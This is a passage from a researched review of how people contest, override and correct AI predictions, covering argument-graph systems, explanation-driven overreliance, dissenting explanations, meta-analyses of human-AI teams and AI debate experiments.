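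It isn't clear that the exchange of arguments produced the gain. The discussion group moved their overall estimates a median of 8.5% of the way toward the model's, compared with 54% in the explanation group. But they had also given a figure for every factor before seeing the model's opinion, while the explanation group had given only an overall prediction. Stating detailed views first may have made people stick to them, with or without a discussion. A group that gave the same figures but had no discussion would have shown how much the discussion added.

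All of these results are about the person's decisions. Ma and colleagues did not score the system's revised predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's arguments made the system more accurate. Of the 48 participants, 11 thought the system changed its opinions too much, and 13 didn't understand how or why it changed them.

Some of the participants' objections were good. The model added 11 points for applicants from the US and subtracted 4 for those from Asia, and 15 participants noticed the bias. But an argument changed the system's assessment only of the applicant under discussion. The underlying model stayed the same, so it still subtracted 4 points for the next applicant from Asia.

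### Changing one claim in an argument graph

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use the term local contestability for corrections that affect only one case. They aim for global contestability, in which correcting one case changes how the system decides others.

They represent a decision as an argument graph, a set of claims that support or attack each other. Every claim starts with a strength between 0 and 1. A formula then adjusts each claim's strength for the claims that support or attack it. If a claim starts at *b*, and its support has strength *s* and its attack has strength *a*, its final strength is

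*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if the support is stronger

*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if the attack is stronger

and it stays at *b* if the two are equal.

Suppose a system must recommend whether an 80-year-old patient with a brain tumor should have a full course of radiotherapy, and its graph has three claims with invented strengths. The claim that the patient should have the full course starts at 0.5. A claim that the patient is otherwise in good condition supports it with strength 0.7, and a claim that a shorter course suits older patients better attacks it with strength 0.6. The support is stronger by 0.1, so the first claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. The system recommends the full course because this is above 0.5.

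A doctor who thinks the system underestimates the patient's age can raise the strength of the attack from 0.6 to 0.8. The result becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.45, and the system no longer makes the recommendation. The doctor could instead add a second attacking claim. The formula combines attacks of strength *a*₁ and *a*₂ into 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂), so the original attack of 0.6 and a new one of 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.8.

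This explanation is faithful because the system calculates its recommendation from the claims and strengths that the doctor sees. The strengths are harder to explain because a language model supplies them.

### A correction that carries over to other patients

Dejl and colleagues built a system called ArgEval to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. A language model read four sets of clinical guidelines and drew up one general graph for each of nine treatments. Each supporting or attacking claim has a condition, such as an age range. For each new patient, the language model extracts the relevant facts from the case description, and the program removes the claims that don't apply and applies the formula to the rest. If a doctor changes a claim in a general graph, the advice therefore changes for every patient to whom that claim applies.

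The researchers tested this on 360 synthetic patients, giving 3,240 patient-treatment pairs. Rules reviewed by an oncologist labeled each treatment as recommended, possibly recommended or not recommended. The researchers chose a moderately accurate version of ArgEval, which matched 80.1% of the labels, and corrected it on a single patient. They adjusted the strengths of claims about the full course of radiotherapy, which the system had ranked too highly for an elderly patient. They also reworded the descriptions of two facts about surgery, because the language model had failed to identify a tumor in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as unsuitable for an operation.

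After these changes, ArgEval matched 87.8% of the labels across all 360 patients, a net gain of 251 labels. The changes must therefore have fixed at least 39% of the 645 labels that were wrong before, but the results don't show how many correct labels the changes made wrong. The same language model matched almost exactly as many labels as the corrected system when asked directly to rate each treatment.

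The researchers made the corrections themselves, knowing the right answers, and left studies with users for future work. The experiment therefore shows that a good correction can carry over to other cases, but not that doctors would supply good ones. A correction could also carry over easily because many of the test patients shared characteristics. The researchers had generated them by combining a few values of five characteristics, so a third had tumors in the thalamus and half were 75 or 85 years old. A correction would probably apply to fewer real patients, who differ in many more ways.

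### Whether structure protects against wrong beliefs

An argument graph has some advantages over a chat. The person can see exactly which claim they changed and can change it back. The calculation is also quick, because it doesn't need a language model once the system has extracted the facts about each patient. Before accepting a new strength, a hospital could recompute the advice for hundreds of past patients and examine every recommendation that changed.

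But a wrong belief changes the result in the same way as a correct one. In the example above, a doctor who mistakenly thinks that older patients do better with a full course can lower the attacking claim from 0.6 to 0.2. The result rises to 0.75, and if the change is global, the system will recommend the full course more strongly for every similar patient. A user can also enter the same objection twice in different words, which raises the attack from 0.6 to 0.84 without adding new information.

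Dejl and colleagues call a system globally contestable if a correction on one case *can* improve its predictions on others. A system could meet this definition even if most of its users made it worse. In their results, different versions of ArgEval using the same language model matched between 44% and 85% of the labels before any correction. The researchers think the range is this wide because any flaw in a general graph affects every later patient.

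Argument-based machine learning is better protected against bad arguments, because the program still has to find rules that fit the data. Možina attached random arguments to as many as 20 examples in each of 25 public datasets, and accuracy did not fall significantly. His conclusion that experts are unlikely to do harm, since their arguments should be better than random ones, is too optimistic. Random arguments are wrong in different ways, but an expert with a mistaken belief will give the same wrong reason for every similar case. Možina set aside deliberately false arguments as unnatural, but an honest misconception could have much the same effect. The program would also treat a rule based on the misconception as less likely to be a coincidence, as it did with the physician's point about platelets.

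Another safeguard is to choose carefully who may argue with the system. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, contrasts his method with explanatory debugging, the approach behind the email program EluciDebug. Explanatory debugging lets end users fit a system to their own preferences, whereas his method draws on the knowledge of domain experts. But experts' reasons can be objectionable even when they are accurate. Four of the seven rules that the loan program learned from the lender's knowledge mentioned the applicant's sex, and one refused credit to women who wanted to buy a bike. Accuracy rose because the program was predicting decisions that lenders had made.

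Checking arguments against data can also block a correction that people need. The pneumonia records supported the asthma rule, so such a check could have blocked the doctors' objection to it. With Možina's method, a doctor could have said that a patient survived *despite* asthma, but this would have constrained only the rules used to explain that patient. In an argument graph, the doctor could have made asthma a strong reason to admit every patient who had it, and the records would not have prevented this.

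## Reviewers who could override a prediction after reading its explanation

A doctor who edits an argument graph changes how the system reaches its advice. Many reviewers instead read a model's recommendation, perhaps with some reasons, and either follow or override it as a whole. The reasons might help them notice a bad recommendation, but might also lead them to drop a sound objection.

When there are two options, the correction rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the harm rate is the share of right recommendations that they override. Explanations that make reviewers more compliant lower both rates. The table uses invented figures for 100 recommendations, 70 of them right.

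| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 12 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| All recommendations followed | 74 | 87 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 69 |

When reviewers see reasons, they follow 13 more recommendations but make only one more correct decision, because they also override half as many wrong recommendations. If only 60 of the 100 recommendations were right, correct decisions would fall from 64 to 62 at the same rates. A rise in agreement is therefore weak evidence that the reasons helped.

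### Screening entries to a health competition

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers, screened 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity, deciding whether each was good enough to advance. They made 3,002 decisions, about 63 per entry.

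OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named the criteria that a failed entry didn't meet. In one condition, evaluators worked without AI. In another they saw only the recommendation, and in the third they also saw GPT-4's written reasons for it. The researchers assigned evaluators to conditions and entries at random.

Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's reasons as plausible narratives that fit its output but offer no real insight into how it reached its recommendation. An evaluator who spotted a bad argument had therefore found a flaw in the explanation, but the recommendation could still be right.

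It is hard to say which recommendations were right, because nobody knows yet which early-stage ideas will work. The researchers compared evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the consultancy Okoone, says the panel had four members. Rejecting an entry that the panel would have advanced counted as a false negative, and advancing one that it would have rejected counted as a false positive. "Decision quality" here therefore means agreement with a few experts, who may have been wrong about some entries. The findings about bad recommendations also come only from those of the 48 entries that GPT-4 got wrong, and having more people read each entry does not increase that number.

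### More agreement but no better decisions

Okoone reports that evaluators who did not see GPT-4's recommendation made the same decision as the model 54% of the time. Agreement was about 75% in both groups that did see it, so seeing the recommendation removed nearly half of the disagreements.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the latest version of the research paper, which found that recommendations alone improved decision quality, while adding reasons produced more compliance but no improvement. The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that people given AI recommendations, with or without reasons, outperformed people working alone. In both versions, adding reasons to recommendations did not improve decision quality further, but it is less certain whether people given reasons did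 better than people without AI.

Agreement was about 75% with or without reasons, probably because reasons increased compliance only with certain recommendations. In the first version of the paper, reasons made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4 on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones.

The latest version finds that reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry. This substantially increased false negatives, although Okoone says that it also reduced false positives. Organizers of a competition might reasonably worry more about false negatives, because a good entry rejected at the first stage is not considered again, while a weak one that passes can still be rejected later.

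The researchers call it a "productive override" when a person recognizes a bad recommendation and rejects it. They found that giving evaluators reasons for the recommendations made productive overrides less common. Neither Wright nor Okoone reports the share of bad recommendations that evaluators overrode in each condition, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

### Whether persuasive text replaces checking

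According to the researchers, whom Wright quotes, reasons suppress overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A reviewer who sees only a recommendation has to look at the entry to see whether it deserves to fail, while one who also reads a fluent paragraph about its weaknesses may feel that the checking is already done.

Records of evaluators' mouse clicks give this idea some support. When GPT-4 failed an entry on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more while considering its recommendation were more likely to override it, particularly if they were shown its reasons. But the clicking may not have caused the overrides. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who already doubted a recommendation may have looked for information to justify rejecting it.

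*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 26 people thought aloud as they decided whether to accept a model's predictions. One task used tables of facts and the other used text. The paper identifies three kinds of intuition that led people to override a prediction.

Suppose a model predicts that a surgeon has a low income. One reviewer may have an intuition about the outcome and override the prediction because surgeons usually earn a lot. Another may have an intuition about the features and override it if the explanation shows that the model relied mostly on the surgeon's marital status, which the reviewer considers a poor reason. A third may have an intuition about the limits of AI and suspect that the model has seen too few surgeons to be trusted on this one.

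Of the three intuitions, only the one about features requires an explanation of the model's reasons. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation can still use the other two to catch an error.

The participants saw two types of explanation. Feature-based explanations scored each feature's contribution to the prediction. With these, people decided no better than they did without AI, and they followed more of the model's wrong predictions. Example-based explanations showed two similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. People followed fewer wrong predictions with these examples and outperformed both the model alone and people alone.

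Chen and colleagues think that examples interfered less with how people form their own opinions. The examples also let people see when the model had made a mistake on a similar case. Their true answers come from outside the model, so they can help show whether its prediction is correct.

This only partly supports the researchers' explanation of the screening results. If reasons can interfere with a reviewer's own opinion, they could reduce overrides without being especially persuasive. But people who have to think aloud are probably paying attention, and feature-based explanations still made them follow more wrong predictions, so a lack of checking can't be the whole problem.

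The comparison is indirect because none of the think-aloud explanations was a written narrative. The participants were also unusual, since 42% described themselves as experts in machine learning or AI. Chen and colleagues call their accuracy results exploratory and cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which example-based explanations worked less well than feature-based ones. The studies used different types of example, and true answers may matter more than the examples themselves.

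### Reasons written to be more or less persuasive

If people comply because they are persuaded, more persuasive reasons should have a greater effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants. Half judged whether people earned more than a certain income, and half whether students would pass a course. For each of 20 cases, participants saw a table of facts and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

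A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw reasons that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The words appeared one at a time to discourage skimming. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

The prompt instructed GPT-4o to give its prediction before its reasons. Because a language model generates text in order, the written reasons could not have influenced the prediction. A flaw in them was therefore only weak evidence that the prediction was wrong, as in the innovation experiment.

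Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive reasons would make people follow GPT-4o more often and decide less accurately. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed GPT-4o significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect with somewhat persuasive reasons. The effect seemed to fade with extremely persuasive reasons, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Giving any plausible reason seems to have mattered more than how forcefully it was worded.

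People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But when they could read the model's reasons, they followed more predictions of both kinds, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so this finding is less certain than their main results.

Reasons could have made people follow GPT-4o's predictions more often without detectably changing their accuracy. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If reasons made people five percentage points more likely to follow both right and wrong predictions, accuracy would rise by two points, which an experiment of this size might well not detect. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, the increase for wrong predictions would have to be about 2.3 times the increase for right ones. The results are compatible with a small benefit, no benefit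 or a small loss.

This experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the content of an explanation or just to its presence. A placebo explanation, which reads smoothly but gives no relevant reason, could separate the two. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) included one and found that confidence rose because text was present, whatever its content. But the judges in that study were language models, so human reviewers might respond differently.

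### Showing readers the case against

Explanations had a similar effect before language models wrote them. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, cite this result and compare an explanation to a lawyer's argument for one side. They propose also giving the reader an argument for the other side.

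The participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The reviews came from the dataset in which an earlier classifier had treated "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. People get at most 62% of these right on their own. The researchers trained two models, one 87% accurate and the other 79%. They then chose 20 reviews on which the models disagreed, including eight that the more accurate model got wrong.

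The analysis covered 178 online participants in four groups, all of whom saw the first model's predictions. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw highlights on the words that supported each prediction. A third saw those highlights plus the second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words. The last group saw the first model's evidence for and against its own prediction.

People who saw the second model's case followed significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw only the supporting words. They also followed fewer than people who saw one model's evidence on both sides, so the benefit didn't come just from having more to read. Accuracy over all 20 reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

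People did not follow more wrong predictions when shown only highlighted words than when shown no explanation, although the researchers expected them to. This may be because colored words are less convincing than a paragraph of prose.

People followed fewer wrong predictions, but they didn't clearly make better decisions. With eight wrong predictions and twelve right ones, accuracy wouldn't change if people followed the wrong ones 15 percentage points less often and the right ones 10 points less often, because each drop affects 1.2 reviews per person.

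Outside the experiment, the net effect could be worse. The first model is more accurate, so it must be right in most of its disagreements with the second. If it is right in three-quarters of them, the same two changes would lower people's accuracy on those reviews by almost four points. The models disagreed on only 10% of the test reviews, which would limit both the benefit and the damage.

The design also does not show whether the second model's reasons mattered, because simply learning that another model disagrees might make people cautious. Testing this would require a group that saw the opposite prediction without highlighted words.

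### When people catch a bad recommendation

Reviewers who know the subject should do better, but they can still accept wrong predictions. According to Harvard SEAS, earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues found that people accept wrong suggestions from AI even when they could have reached the right answer alone. In the screening experiment, reasons affected experts and volunteers in much the same way. This is weaker evidence about the effect of knowledge than it seems, because the researchers counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, and didn't test what they knew about health. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and Chouldechova in which less experienced child-welfare workers followed an algorithm's risk scores closely, while senior workers tended to investigate further on their own.

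People also do better when a claim is easy to check. Reingold and colleagues describe maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations did reduce reliance on wrong answers. A path drawn through a maze is plainly wrong if it crosses a wall, whereas highlighted words in a hotel review don't show whether a prediction is wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* attributes the maze result to people weighing the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefits. They have little reason to check an explanation if checking takes as much effort as doing the task. This may explain why written reasons swayed the competition's evaluators on matters of opinion but not on matters of fact, which they could look up in the entry.

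Better checking can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. In an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people without relevant expertise reviewed an AI system's quality scores.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores overruled | 65.8% | 79.1% |
| Right scores followed | 92.9% | 95.2% |

By the break-even rule, overrides at these rates would raise accuracy as long as the system was right less than about 90% of the time without explanations, or 94% with them. This assumes that every correct score the reviewers overruled became an error. Explanations therefore widened the range of system accuracy in which human review was useful, the opposite of what the screening experiment found.

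Extra time helps only if people use it to form or test an opinion. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, participants who read extremely persuasive reasons took longest to decide but weren't more accurate. Chen and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues got people to use explanations more selectively by making them think harder, such as by slowing them down, though people liked the system less. Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the recommendation, much as participants in Ma and colleagues' admissions study did. Doing so would help test the explanation proposed for the screening results. If written reasons no longer increased compliance, they had probably been keeping people from forming their own view. If they still increased it, they were changing people's minds.

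Reviewers can't catch a flaw in an explanation they choose not to read. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could consult an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the system penalized borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

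## Pooled experiments and the dispute over human correction

Reviewers improved on a model's decisions in some of the experiments above and made them worse in others. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, can show which is more common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

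Many of the experiments had several conditions or measures, so there were 370 effect sizes in all. The researchers put them on a common scale with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, a *g* of −0.23 is a difference of 2.3 points.

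On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and the loss was slightly larger in those tasks (*g* = −0.27).

Results varied widely, and much depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the design and the model's accuracy the same across different tasks.

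| Task | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the model's errors, and more if they introduced any of their own. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. This is plausible, but the pooled experiments also differed in many other ways.

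*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using language-model agents to find the papers and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

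The agents may have missed papers or misread them. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and so did a separate agent built on another company's model. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full review, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Showing how many eligible papers the system overlooks would require larger independent checks.

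### What the averages can say about objections

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The averages are therefore evidence about overrides and other assisted decisions, and provide very little evidence about objections used to retrain a model or change its rules. The clinicians in the Boston hospital study might have predicted deaths less accurately than the model and still helped find its faulty rules.

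Even when people overrode the AI, the pooled data don't record whether anyone disputed an explanation. The researchers could only compare experiments with AI explanations to experiments without them. In 2024 they found no significant difference. In 2026, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working without AI (*p* = 0.002), but the researchers report no such link for gains over the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. They also examined many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so the *p*-value is weaker evidence than it looks.

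An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects. Explanations helped people catch wrong quality scores in one experiment described above, but made evaluators less likely to reject bad recommendations in the innovation-screening experiment.

When the AI outperformed the people, the negative average means that people's changes usually did not meet the break-even rule. It doesn't show whether they corrected too few errors or changed too many right answers to wrong ones.

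### The argument that correction will do more and more harm

German has a verb, *verschlimmbessern*, for making something worse by trying to improve it. An article from a psychology magazine, In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, applies the word to people who correct highly accurate AI systems. Its argument has three premises:

1. Models are more accurate than people on a growing number of tasks.
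2. People usually can't tell which of a model's outputs are wrong.
3. They change some of its outputs anyway.

Suppose someone picks 100 of a model's answers to yes-or-no questions at random and reverses them. If the model is right 80% of the time, about 20 of the reversals correct an error and 80 make a right answer wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, only about five correct an error.

For the first premise, In-Mind cites a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans with about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for an AI system. For the third, it suggests that people want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, and that they trust human judgment more than a machine's. They also tend to act as if a system is less reliable than it is, even when they have seen its accuracy.

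People's ability to spot errors may decline as well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who consulted a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the successful participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. But people may have had longer conversations about harder questions, which would also explain the lower accuracy.

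The meta-analyses don't clearly show that harm is growing. The average loss went from −0.23 in the 2024 analysis to −0.35 in the 2026 one, but the intervals overlap widely. Without outliers, the figures are −0.25 and −0.20. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

The argument also assumes that people won't become more willing to accept a model's answers as it improves. If they override it less often, the harm could stay the same or shrink. Their willingness to do so depends largely on whether In-Mind is right that people underestimate these systems even when they know the figures.

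### Why a less accurate person may still be worth hearing

People who are less accurate than a model can still improve its predictions if they know some of the cases in which it goes wrong. Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 900 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor working alone would make correct predictions for 700. If the doctor reverses only the model's predictions for 40 patients with asthma, and 30 of those predictions were wrong, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

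The results on relative ability don't refute this, because they are averages over people who mostly had no special knowledge of the model's errors. But they suggest that such knowledge is uncommon among people who are worse at the task than the model, so anyone who proposes human correction needs a reason to think the people involved have it.

A second reply is that tests can overstate a model's lead over people when the test data contain the same spurious feature as the training data. For example, a doctor who overrode the pneumonia model's asthma rule would have looked wrong on the hospital's records. Even if the remedy is better test data rather than more overrides, as critics of human correction could argue, somebody has to suspect the feature before anyone knows what data to collect. The pneumonia project's developers suspected it when they read the asthma rule.

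Some errors also do more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that keeping people involved in decisions such as cancer diagnosis or bail can be worthwhile even if they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent rare but very harmful errors. If reviewers catch two missed cancers but add 20 false alarms, accuracy falls by 18 cases. Their involvement is still worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. This argument holds only if people do catch the very harmful errors, which we can't tell from the pooled averages.

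Accuracy is not the only reason to allow objections. When a model refuses someone a loan or a university place, that person has a strong claim to dispute the grounds, particularly if the model counted their nationality against them, as the admissions model in the discussion experiment did. In-Mind notes that the human decision-maker is often legally and ethically responsible for the outcome, and that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

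A right to contest a decision requires someone to consider the objection, but not to accept it. Accepting too many mistaken appeals may harm other people. Appeals are also one-sided, because applicants rarely contest a decision that wrongly favors them.

### Whether people can learn to pick out the errors

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people correct a model when they know it is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people in the UK each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered, questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered three of the four correctly.

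Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, a correction rate of 38%. Their overall score implies that they were wrong on about 18% of the questions the model got right. The correction rate was therefore about 2.1 times this error rate, but it had to be more than three times as high for participants to outscore a model that is right 75% of the time.

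However, participants moved toward the model's answer only about half as far when it was wrong as when it was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it. In 40 of the 72 successful conversations, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the right answer from its replies. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer after earlier giving the wrong one. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working with models that are more consistent or that hide their errors.

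Half of the participants first read a model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the other participants, which was not a significant difference. But those who read the arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it had got right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result fits the earlier experiment with hotel reviews, in which people followed fewer wrong predictions when they saw another model's case against those predictions.

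The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they read GPT-4's written answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. One group also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. That group scored 73%, and the other scored 74%.

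Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when that answer was wrong. The researchers offered some participants a $15 bonus for each right answer, but this didn't prevent the rise in confidence. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. For example, a participant might confirm one true statement in GPT-4's answer and then trust its conclusion more.

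But online sources may simply mislead laypeople on some of these questions. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to measure, for comparison, how people's beliefs change when they do the same research without having seen GPT-4's answer. A group of ten people worked without AI and scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but the group is too small to show that seeing those answers lowered the others' scores.

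### Hearing both sides of an argument

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The method is based on the idea that judges benefit from seeing arguments for both answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it in experiments with 507 people, using claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. A comparison group instead questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for either the true or the false statement.

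| | Debate (92 people) | One-sided argument (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong judgments corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right judgments spoiled | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

The people who read only one side often changed their minds, but about equally from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The people who read a debate corrected 35% of their wrong judgments and changed 11% of their right ones to wrong. The improvement was statistically significant, though the debate group happened to start well below chance, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups, 232 people in all, read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. When we combine the three groups' answers from before any discussion, accuracy rises from 48% to 59%, so a smaller but still substantial gain seems likely.

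This experiment used arguments from AI to correct people's judgments, whereas the dispute is about people correcting a model's. The results are still relevant because they show that people can become more selective about which of their beliefs to change, but they don't show that people become accurate enough to overrule a good model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85% of the time before reading any debate, so replacing its choices with those of people who had read one would have greatly reduced accuracy.

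The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall was not statistically significant, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when a judge lacks information, and the stronger models may already have known most of the facts.

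### Letting people correct only some cases

Despite its argument, In-Mind doesn't recommend removing people from decisions. It says doing so would be impractical and often unethical, and would rule out people and AI together doing better than AI alone. One of its proposals is that people review only some cases. The system would decide alone when it is confident and the person tends to do badly on similar cases, and would pass the rest to the person. In-Mind also proposes that the system tell people which kinds of case it handles poorly.

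There is little direct evidence on such arrangements. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their combined result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the task this way could have done substantial harm or good. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labor did better relative to the stronger party than those without it (*p* = 0.031). That comparison was exploratory, and it included arrangements in which people and AI did different parts of the same task rather than reviewing different cases.

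A system could also accept only the corrections people are confident about. In the debate experiments, 61% of people's judgments after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of the judgments met that threshold. Confidence is a less reliable guide when people hear only one side. People who read a one-sided argument became more confident, from 57% to 73% on average, but no more accurate.

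A more serious weakness of sending people only the model's doubtful cases is that a spurious feature can make the model confident and wrong. The pneumonia model could have been confident that an asthmatic patient was at low risk, so a doctor who saw only its doubtful cases might never have seen such a case. A hospital could reduce this risk by also sending doctors a random sample of the confident predictions, or by asking them to review the model's rules, as the Boston researchers did. It would also have to let patients contest a confident decision, since they may know something about their case that isn't in the records.
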